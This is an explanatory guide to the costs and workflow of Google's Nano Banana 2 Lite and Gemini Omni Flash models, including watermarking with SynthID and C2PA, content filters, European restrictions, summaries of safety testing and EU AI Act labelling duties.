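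Upscaling a 360p draft to 720p costs $0.058 per second, slightly less than the $0.070 for generating a clip at 720p, but the upscaled clip will show less real detail.

Larger sizes offer no such saving. A 1080p or 4K clip costs exactly as much as a 720p clip plus upscaling, so a developer can make a clip at 720p, check it, and pay for 4K only if it is good enough.

### The cost of editing a video

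Each edit produces a whole new clip, so the developer pays for the full length again even if only the colour of a lamp changes. Google also charges $1.50 per million input tokens and counts up to 5,792 tokens for each second of video, so a ten-second input clip can add almost nine cents.

At launch, a ten-second clip with three edits could cost $4.31, which covers four clips plus the largest possible input charge for each edit. The same work costs up to $3.04 in version 1.2. Text and thinking tokens are extra, at $9 per million.

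Input pictures matter much less. Each costs about $0.0017, so even ten would add less than two cents to a video.

### What the list price leaves out

Google Cloud charges only for requests that return code 200, the standard web code for success, so requests that fail with an error are free. A picture that puts a lamp on the wrong side of a chair still counts as a success, so the developer pays for it and pays again to generate another.

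A more useful figure is the cost of each picture the shop can use:

cost per usable picture = price per picture / share of pictures that are usable

If the shop keeps one in four pictures from the Lite model, each usable picture costs $0.134, the same as one picture from Nano Banana Pro. The Lite model saves money over Nano Banana 2 only if its share of usable pictures is more than half that of Nano Banana 2. The shop would have to measure both shares on a sample of its own products.

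Retries cost more with video than with images. Google said in August that creators "already generate several videos before landing on the right one". In K-Dense's test of scientific videos, 16 of 34 clips were reliable on the first attempt. At that rate and the launch price, each reliable ten-second clip would cost about $2.15. Other subjects may need fewer attempts, since scientific accuracy is an unusually strict standard.

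Reviewing the results also costs money. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour and spends ten seconds on each picture adds 5.6 cents per picture, more than the price of generating it with the Lite model. For a business that checks every picture, a more reliable model could be cheaper overall even at a higher list price.

Developers also face rate limits, which cap how many requests they can make in a given time. Generating 8,000 pictures one after another, at four seconds each, would take almost nine hours. A program can finish sooner by sending many requests at once, up to its rate limit. Large customers can reserve capacity for a week, a month, three months or a year, and their cost per picture then depends on how much of that capacity they use.

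Google has not published what it spends to generate an image or a second of video, so the November price cut could reflect a more efficient model, a smaller profit or both. On 1 December, Google doubled the price of its text model Gemini 4 Carbon when an introductory offer ended. It has not described the prices of Nano Banana 2 Lite or Omni Flash as introductory, but a business that depends on them should allow for an increase.

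## Turning a generated image into a video

In June 2026, Google charged about a dollar for each attempt at a ten-second clip with Gemini Omni Flash. A furniture shop making a clip of its lamp and armchair would have had to pay again if the chair stood in the wrong place. In its launch post, Google suggested trying out ideas as still pictures in Nano Banana 2 Lite first, then having Gemini Omni Flash animate only the favorite.

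### The steps

1. The shop's program sends the Lite model photographs of the lamp and armchair, with descriptions of 20 different rooms. It should ask for widescreen or upright pictures, because Omni Flash makes video only in those two shapes.
2. Someone looks through the 20 pictures, picks one and asks the Lite model for any corrections.
3. The program sends the finished picture to Omni Flash in a new request, with a prompt that describes the movement and sound.
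4. Omni Flash returns a clip, and the shop asks for changes in ordinary language, such as "Make it evening. Keep everything else the same."

The picture already shows the furniture, colours and light, so the video prompt can focus on what happens. The shop might write that the camera moves slowly towards the armchair in one continuous shot, the lamp comes on after three seconds, and a curtain stirs in the breeze. For sound, it might ask for the click of the switch, distant birdsong and no dialogue.

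Google's developer guide recommends high-resolution images, but the Lite model's 1K limit should do little harm because Omni Flash itself generates video at no more than 720p, even when a developer requests 4K. If Lite's widescreen images have the same dimensions as Nano Banana 2's, they are slightly larger than a 720p video frame.

The shop can edit the clip without uploading it again because the Interactions API stores it. In June, Google allowed up to three edits in a row.

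### First frame or reference image

Google's launch post describes passing the generated image to Omni Flash "as a reference", while *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* describes using it as a starting frame. Omni Flash accepts both, and the choice affects how much of the image the video preserves.

Using the image as the video's first frame keeps its composition, which is usually what someone wants after picking one composition out of 20. Using it as a reference may put the same chair into a new scene, which works better when the shop likes the chair but wants to see it somewhere else.

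Developers can mark the role by typing tags in angle brackets in the prompt. The table uses the tag names from Google's guide, and the last row requires version 1.1 or later.

| Tags | Effect | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST_FRAME | The clip opens on the picture | The camera moves towards the armchair in the chosen room |
| IMAGE_REF_0 | The subject or style of the picture appears in a new scene | The same armchair stands on a terrace |
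| FIRST_FRAME and IMAGE_REF_0 | The clip opens on one picture and takes a subject from another | Someone carries the lamp into the room |
| FIRST_FRAME and LAST_FRAME | The clip moves from one picture to the other | The room changes from day to night |

Reference numbers start at zero, so the second image is IMAGE_REF_1. For complicated requests, the guide has a longer prompt format that begins with a list of every file and its role. Google also suggests ending such a prompt with a plain instruction, such as "Use this image as the starting frame."

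The shop can control movement cheaply by specifying the last frame. It can use the Lite model to edit the chosen picture so that the lamp is on and the window is dark, then send both versions to Omni Flash. The edit costs 3.4 cents and lets the shop see how the clip should end before paying for any video. The Lite model can make mistakes when changing day to night, though, so someone should check that the furniture still matches.

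### What the whole workflow costs

Suppose the shop makes 20 images, turns one into a ten-second clip and edits the clip three times. The table uses Google's rounded prices for 720p video, $0.10 per second at launch and $0.07 for version 1.2.

| | June 2026 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 images | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| One ten-second clip | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Three edits, each returning ten seconds | $3.00 | $2.10 |
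| Total | $4.67 | $3.47 |
| Share spent on images | 14% | 19% |

The edits are the largest item because Google charges for each one as new video. Gerstenhaber gave the launch price per second of output for both generation and editing, and Google Cloud's price list has no lower rate for edits.

Conversational edits let the user fix a small mistake without starting again with a new prompt, but the user still pays for a full clip. *Nowe Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Fabryka 15-sekundowych reklam* (2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, could give a different impression, because it presents these edits as a way to avoid rendering the whole scene again.

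Charges for the video that goes into each edit could raise the totals to $4.93 and $3.73.

Version 1.2 can also make 15-second clips. For one clip and three edits, the shop would pay for 60 seconds of video and spend $4.87 in total, slightly more than the ten-second version cost in June before input charges.

### Drafting in images or in 360p video

At launch prices, a picture cost about one-thirtieth as much as a ten-second clip. The shop could try 20 ideas as pictures and turn one into a clip for $1.67, compared with $20 to make clips of all 20.

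The same price difference applies to corrections. Making the wall blue costs the shop 3.4 cents in the still image and a dollar in the video, so it makes sense to fix everything visible in the still first and save video edits for problems that appear only in motion.

A still image can't show whether the camera moves too fast, whether the lamp comes on at the right moment or whether the music suits the room. A 360p video is the better draft for checking these. In version 1.2, a ten-second draft costs 23 cents, about as much as seven images. A three-second draft, the shortest allowed, costs 7 cents, about as much as two images.

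Google's Draft Room app, which compares 360p drafts side by side, is designed for such choices. The shop could give every draft the same first frame and vary only the camera movement, so any difference it liked or disliked would probably come from the movement.

iMagazine describes a similar order of work for version 1.2, in which the user drafts at low resolution, makes corrections in conversation, and enlarges the clip only after approving it. For the shop, that changes the cost considerably:

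- 20 images cost $0.67.
- One ten-second draft and three edits, all at 360p, cost $0.93.
- Upscaling the final clip to 720p costs $0.35.

The total is $1.95, compared with $3.47 for doing all the video work at 720p. The shop loses some real detail, which may be acceptable for a plain armchair on a phone screen but isn't worth the savings for a product with a printed label.

### Google's demonstration apps

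Google published three apps with the launch that use both models, and invited developers to copy and change them.

The Anywhere app starts with a selfie or another photograph. Nano Banana 2 Lite makes pictures of the person at dozens of famous landmarks. When the user clicks a picture, Omni Flash turns it into a video clip of the place. At launch prices, 24 landmark pictures would cost 81 cents, and each ten-second clip would cost another dollar. Clips of all 24 would cost $24, so a developer who offered such an app for free would need to limit the number of clips.

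Space Lift does the same for interior design. The user uploads a photograph of a room, and the Lite model redesigns it in several styles. When the user taps a video button on a favourite design, Omni Flash turns it into a video clip. The clip is useful for deciding on a style, but it may show corners that were outside the original photograph. Omni Flash has to invent those corners, so the user can't rely on them to judge whether a wardrobe would fit.

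Omni product studio comes closest to what the furniture shop needs. Nano Banana 2 Lite generates a still picture of a product, and Omni Flash turns it into a short video for an online shop.

In Anywhere and Space Lift, the user picks the picture, so the developer doesn't have to pay someone or write software to do it. This also makes some of the waiting less noticeable, because the user sees pictures within seconds and waits for video only after asking for it.

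### How companies use the models

Most of what companies have said about the models comes from quotations Google chose for its own announcements. These quotations are good evidence of where the models are available but weak evidence of how well they work.

The advertising group WPP gives the most specific account. Its chief innovation officer, Elav Horwitz, told Google in June that WPP had added Omni Flash to its marketing platform, WPP Open. Horwitz said teams had tested it for adapting advertisements to different places, swapping products and changing visual styles for clients, but did not mention a finished campaign. Horwitz also praised the model's use of audio references, which the public API did not accept, so WPP's early access may have included features that other developers lacked.

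The other companies mainly offer the models to their own customers:

- Adobe said in June that it was bringing both models to Firefly, its AI studio for creative work. By August, Google reported that Omni Flash was in Firefly and showed a video of its editing features.
- Figma offers both in Weave, a canvas on which designers connect each step to the next. Its creative director, Itay Schiff, recommended the Lite model for trying ideas quickly, and later praised Omni Flash for letting teams attach references and branch off different versions of a clip.
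- Runway lets users start with a prompt, an image or a video and then generate or edit with Omni Flash. Its chief creative officer, Jamie Umpherson, called it "another way" for users to move between ideas.
- Invideo's creative director, Nishant Tahilramani, was most interested in combining the model's visual effects with footage from ordinary film crews.

Weave is the clearest commercial example of the combined workflow, because a designer can connect an image from Nano Banana 2 Lite to a video step that uses Gemini Omni Flash. Schiff gave no figures for how often customers do this.

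Louisa Guo of GMI Cloud, which sells access to many models, told Google in August that Omni Flash was accurate enough for educational videos and that "the details hold up under scrutiny". K-Dense, however, had found serious scientific errors in 14 of its 34 clips. K-Dense tested an earlier version, so the model may have improved, but Guo offered no measurements of any improvement.

Independent writers have mostly discussed how advertisers could use the models. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* argues that the two models suit companies that need many digital advertisements. It mentions that Meta is reportedly building a system to produce advertisements, including video, from a product image and a budget. Meta's project shows demand for the idea, although it is not an example of Google's models in use.

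iMagazine calls version 1.2 a factory for 15-second advertisements. It points out that 15 seconds is the standard length of an advertisement that viewers can't skip before a YouTube video, and reports that Google is adding the model to Google Ads. It also says that clothes keep their cut while the person wearing them turns all the way round, but it gives no test results.

Early users' enthusiasm does not settle the matter either, because their posts record first impressions. Agentpedia collected posts from the days around the launch, including one by the Japanese creator taziku_co, who thought that skill in directing edits would now matter more than generating clips. In August, Foster (2026) reported in *Google shows us how to be a world class creative* that Google had signed up Susan Credle, known for leading creative work at the agency FCB. Credle made work with Google Flow, but she did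 so as part of Google's own promotion.

No advertiser seems to have published how many clips it made, how many it used and what the finished advertisements cost. Those figures would be the most useful ones for the furniture shop.

### Where the workflow breaks down

Faults in the still carry into the video. If the Lite model draws the armchair with three legs, a clip that uses the picture as its first frame will open on a three-legged chair. If the brand name on the lamp's box is blurred, the picture won't give Omni Flash the correct name. Whoever chooses the picture needs to check for small errors as well as good composition.

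Even if the image is accurate, the video may not be, because the image shows only one side of the chair. If the camera moves behind the chair, Omni Flash has to make up the back, which may look convincing but differ from the chair the shop sells. The shop can reduce this risk by sending photographs of the other sides as reference images, or avoid it by keeping the camera in front.

Products and faces can also change as they move, even if version 1.2 has made this less common. According to iMagazine, Google DeepMind was still working in November on fast sports action, sudden scene changes and complex physics. A clip of someone dancing in a dress is much harder to get right than a slow approach to an armchair, which involves none of these. The shop should check the product again after every edit, even if it asked only for different lighting.

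Waiting times are hard to plan for because Google's guide says only that they depend on the clip's length, its resolution and how busy the API is. At K-Dense's average of 39 seconds per clip, a clip with three edits would take roughly two and a half minutes if edits are as fast as new clips. Making twenty images one after another takes about 80 seconds, so the shop would wait almost four minutes in total, not counting the time spent looking at the results. An app can show pictures while a customer waits, but for video it will probably need a progress bar or a notification.

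Finally, someone has to choose the picture. Looking through 20 pictures at ten seconds each takes just over three minutes. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour would cost $1.11 for that time, more than the 67 cents that the pictures cost to make. For a catalogue of 8,000 products, the shop would have 160,000 pictures, and reviewing them would take about 444 hours and cost almost $8,900. The pictures themselves would cost about $5,400, and a ten-second clip of every product another $5,600 in version 1.2. The shop could make fewer drafts of each product or have software discard the obvious failures.

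## Watermarks, content filters and regional limits

Google marks AI-generated media in two ways so that people can check where it came from. SynthID is an invisible watermark in the picture, and C2PA Content Credentials are a signed record attached to the file. Google also blocks some requests, with stricter limits in much of Europe.

### How the two marks work

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder hides a signal in a finished picture by changing it slightly, in a way that people should not notice. The decoder later checks a picture for that signal.

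Google can use the encoder with any image model because it works on finished pictures. The decoder needs only the picture being checked, which is useful because someone who finds a suspicious picture on social media doesn't have the unmarked original or the prompt.

The watermark also contains a payload, a short message of several bits. Google adapts this message to different models, users and settings, so a check can reveal more than whether the mark is there. The designers have to balance the payload against picture quality and robustness, the mark's ability to survive changes to the picture. A stronger signal would be easier to detect but might become visible.

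Gowal and colleagues aim for the encoder to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture. For a picture that Nano Banana 2 Lite generates in four seconds, that would be under 0.4 seconds.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the group behind the standard. Its credentials are metadata stored in the file alongside the picture. They can record which tool made the picture and how someone edited it later, and a digital signature lets software detect changes to the record. When Raisinghani introduced Nano Banana 2, she wrote that using both marks shows "not just if AI was used, but how".

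The credentials contain more detail than the watermark but are easier to lose. According to Gowal and colleagues, metadata often disappears by accident. The SynthID watermark is embedded in the image itself, so it can remain after the credentials are gone.

### Which outputs have which mark

| Output | SynthID | C2PA credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Omni Flash in the Gemini app, Google Flow or YouTube | Yes | Yes |
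| Omni Flash through the API | Yes | Yes, according to Artlist |
| Nano Banana 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Very probably | Unclear |

The first row comes from Google DeepMind's product page for Omni. For the API, Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* confirms that every video has a SynthID watermark but does not mention C2PA. Artlist reports that all outputs of version 1.1 have both.

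Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2 Lite mentions neither the SynthID watermark nor the credentials. But Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google was using SynthID on all its AI-generated imagery, and it has no obvious reason to exempt the Lite model. The credentials are less certain, so developers who need them may want to inspect a file from the API before relying on them.

Anyone can check a picture or video for SynthID by uploading it to the Gemini app. When Google announced Omni in May, it also named Gemini in Chrome and Google Search as places to check, but Google DeepMind's product page lists both as "coming soon".

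People used the checker in the Gemini app more than 20 million times between its launch in November 2025 and late February 2026, according to Raisinghani. That is roughly 200,000 checks a day. Over a similar period, people made an average of about 200 million Nano Banana images a day, about a thousand for every check. Most people who see an AI-generated picture evidently never check it, and an invisible watermark doesn't help them unless a website checks for it automatically and displays a label.

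### How reliable SynthID is

A watermark detector can miss a mark that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive). Making the detector more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate and then measure how many marks the detector misses.

Gowal and colleagues set the false positive rate at 0.1%, the share of unmarked pictures wrongly flagged as marked. They then altered marked pictures in many ordinary ways, such as compression, and averaged the share of marks the detector missed. They also asked people to look for visible flaws in pictures with and without the watermark. On both measures, SynthID did better than the other watermarks they tested.

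These are Google's own tests. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies, not the exact system that marks pictures from Nano Banana 2 Lite. They concentrated on still images, so the results do not show how often the mark in an Omni Flash video survives compression or resizing.

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how many of the pictures being checked have the mark:

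share of positive results that are correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of pictures with the mark, t is the share of marks the detector finds, and f is the false positive rate. The table assumes that t is 100% and f is 0.1%.

| Pictures with the mark | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

A positive result is strong evidence when a person checks one picture because it looks suspicious, but if a website scans a million pictures and only a thousand of them have the mark, about half of its positive results will be wrong. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to eventually scan most of what people share on the web automatically. The table does not show how often the Gemini app is wrong, because Google can choose a stricter threshold for its own services or have the detector give no answer in doubtful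 cases.

The watermark also has to withstand attempts to remove it or add it to images that Google's models did not make. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they focused on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

### What a mark proves

A missing SynthID mark does not prove that a picture is real. The picture could come from a camera, from another company's image model, or from a Google model whose mark the detector missed. Missing C2PA credentials are even weaker evidence, because they are easy to lose.

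Finding a watermark is much better evidence, but it does not prove that the whole scene is fake, because Google marks edited videos as well as new ones. If someone films a real street and asks Omni Flash to make the lighting more dramatic, the result will have a watermark even though the street and the people were real. The C2PA record, if it is still attached, could show that the video was edited rather than generated from scratch.

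Gowal and colleagues distinguish this kind of check from software that tries to recognise AI-generated pictures by their appearance. They consider such software generally less reliable. Even when it is right, it usually cannot identify which model made the picture.

### Filters on prompts and results

Omni Flash filters both prompts and finished videos. The first filter blocks prompts that break Google's usage policies. The second is necessary because an innocent prompt can produce an unacceptable video. Google says the filters vary by region, so a prompt that works in one country could fail in another.

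The policies forbid using the model for dangerous or illegal activities, attacks on the security of online services, misinformation or misrepresentation, and sexually explicit, violent or hateful material. Misrepresentation is probably the hardest of these for software to detect. For example, a video of a crowded shop looks the same whether the owner uses it as an illustration or as proof that the shop is popular.

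For Nano Banana 2 Lite, Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its safety policies aim to prevent:

- sexual abuse or exploitation of children
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

The list doesn't mention impersonation or faked evidence, though it isn't exhaustive. It appears to come from Google's general policies for Gemini, which is mainly a text model. That would explain why the list includes medical advice.

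Google also prevents developers from uploading or editing images of "certain recognizable people" with Omni Flash. Its guide does not name them or explain how the filter identifies them. Even with the person's permission, the filter may reject an image. During the preview, one developer reported that it rejected a photograph of an artist who had licensed their likeness for AI-generated video. An advertiser that has paid to use a celebrity's likeness would be safer testing the photograph before planning a campaign around the model.

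This rule protects famous people more than private ones. A filter for prominent faces is unlikely to recognise somebody's neighbour or former colleague, so private people depend on the usage policy and the other filters for protection.

### Stricter limits in Europe

Two further limits apply in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom:

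- Users cannot upload or edit images that contain minors.
- Users cannot edit or extend videos that they upload, although they can still edit and extend videos that Omni Flash made.

Google gives no reason for these limits in its guide. The places on the list have similar data protection laws, which may be why Google treats them alike.

A furniture shop in Berlin could use Omni Flash to generate a clip of its armchair and then change the lighting, but it could not upload footage of its showroom and edit that. A shop in New York could do both. A business that edits videos its customers upload would have to exclude most of Europe or use a different model there.

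The rule on minors could also interrupt the workflow of drafting images and then animating them. If a British shop used Nano Banana 2 Lite to make a picture of a child reading in an armchair, Omni Flash's filter would probably reject it, even though the child does not exist. The shop would do better to leave children out of images it plans to animate.

These limits come from Google's guide to version 1.1, as it stood at the end of October 2026. Developers using version 1.2 should check whether Google has changed them.

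### Why Google restricted speech editing

Omni Flash can change what a person says in an existing video, but Google has not released that ability. In the May model card, Google DeepMind wrote that it was restricting the feature while working out how to offer it "safely and responsibly". Google gave a similar reason in its announcement and did not describe a particular danger.

The danger, however, is that changing only the words in a real recording leaves everything else genuine, so viewers who recognize the person and the occasion have little reason to doubt what they hear. In a wholly invented video, the face, voice, room and movements all have to be convincing. The rule on recognizable people might stop a fake video of a president giving a speech, but not one of a local doctor apologizing.

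Google made an exception for avatars, digital likenesses that users create of themselves. According to eWeek, users must first record themselves saying a series of numbers. This makes it harder to create an avatar from a photograph of someone else or an old recording. The headline of The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) says Google held back the avatar mode, but the summary correctly names speech editing as the restricted feature.

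The restriction does not cover new dialogue in clips that users make with Omni Flash. It still applied in version 1.1, where Google's guide lists voice editing as unsupported. It probably remains in version 1.2, since Oberoi does not list changing the words in existing footage among that version's improvements. Google DeepMind published a separate model card for version 1.2 on 5 November, according to its *Model cards* page, and developers whose products depend on speech editing should check that card first.

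### Safety testing

Google DeepMind's model cards describe similar safety tests for both models, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something it should not.

| Kind of test | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Automated and human tests during and after training | Yes | Yes |
| Red teaming by specialists | Yes | Yes, by people outside the development team |
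| Automated red teaming on a large scale | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Separate checks by evaluators outside the development team | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Ethics and safety review before release | Yes | Yes |

Automated red teaming uses software to try far more prompts than people could write by hand. For Omni Flash, Google DeepMind looked at both deliberate misuse and ordinary requests that accidentally lead to a harmful video.

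Both cards show that Google ran safety tests, but neither gives the results as numbers. Nano Banana 2 Lite's card gives its score for editing text (968 points, plus or minus 10), but not how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often harmful pictures get past the filters, or how often the filters block harmless ones.

Google has published such figures for other models. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports numerical changes in safety scores.

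The details are also hard to find. For more on content safety, the image model's card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, which then refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro for acceptable uses and known limitations. Developers looking for details about the image model therefore end up reading about a larger model that writes text.

### The frontier safety assessment

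Google also has a Frontier Safety Framework for the most severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

Google did not report separate tests of Nano Banana 2 Lite against these thresholds. Google DeepMind instead reasoned from a stronger model:

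1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's most generally capable model at the time, and it did not reach any of the thresholds.
2. Nano Banana 2 Lite is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.
3. Nano Banana 2 Lite is therefore unlikely to reach any of them either.

This argument is reasonable for dangers that depend on knowledge and planning. If the larger model cannot give enough help to someone planning a cyberattack, a small model built for cheap pictures almost certainly cannot either, so repeating every test on it would probably reveal little.

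The argument does not work for harms that come from the pictures themselves. Nano Banana 2 Lite is less capable in general than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it can make images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produces only text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results therefore cannot show how convincingly Nano Banana 2 Lite can imitate a person's face or fake a photograph of a flood. The framework does cover manipulation, but tests of a model's writing are a poor guide to the effect of a realistic picture.

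The Lite model's speed and low price also matter for misuse. At the standard rate, $100 buys almost 3,000 pictures, and with batch processing it buys almost 6,000. Someone who wants to fill a website with fake customer photographs only needs pictures that look real enough, not the most intelligent model available, so the low cost helps them just as it helps an honest shop.

The content filters, usage policies and watermarks are meant to address these risks, and Google's red teams may have tested for them. The frontier assessment provides no evidence about these risks. The May card for Omni Flash contains no frontier assessment, even though a realistic video with speech could be more persuasive than a still picture.

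### The EU's marking rule

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that make or use AI to label content that looks authentic but is not, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026), published shortly before the rules took effect. The law gave providers of existing systems more time to add technical marking to their output.

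That extra time ended on 2 December. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers of generative AI systems on the EU market before 2 August must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (iMagazine, 2026) gives the same date and lists text, images, audio and video as the media covered.

Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite and the Omni Flash preview before 2 August, so the December date appears to apply to both. Omni Flash 1.1 and 1.2 came later. If the law treats them as new systems, Google had to mark their output from release. This matters little in practice, because Google was already putting SynthID in every Omni Flash video.

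A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google, 3% is far more than €15 million.

Jarovsky also describes a ban that took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Google's policies already prohibited sexually explicit content, so the ban changes little about what its users may request, but it gives Google a stronger reason to make sure its filters work.

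The furniture shop may have its own duty to label the picture, which shows a real lamp and a real armchair in a living room that does not exist. Customers could easily mistake it for a photograph, and they cannot see the SynthID watermark. A shop that sells in the EU should therefore check whether it must also add a visible label.
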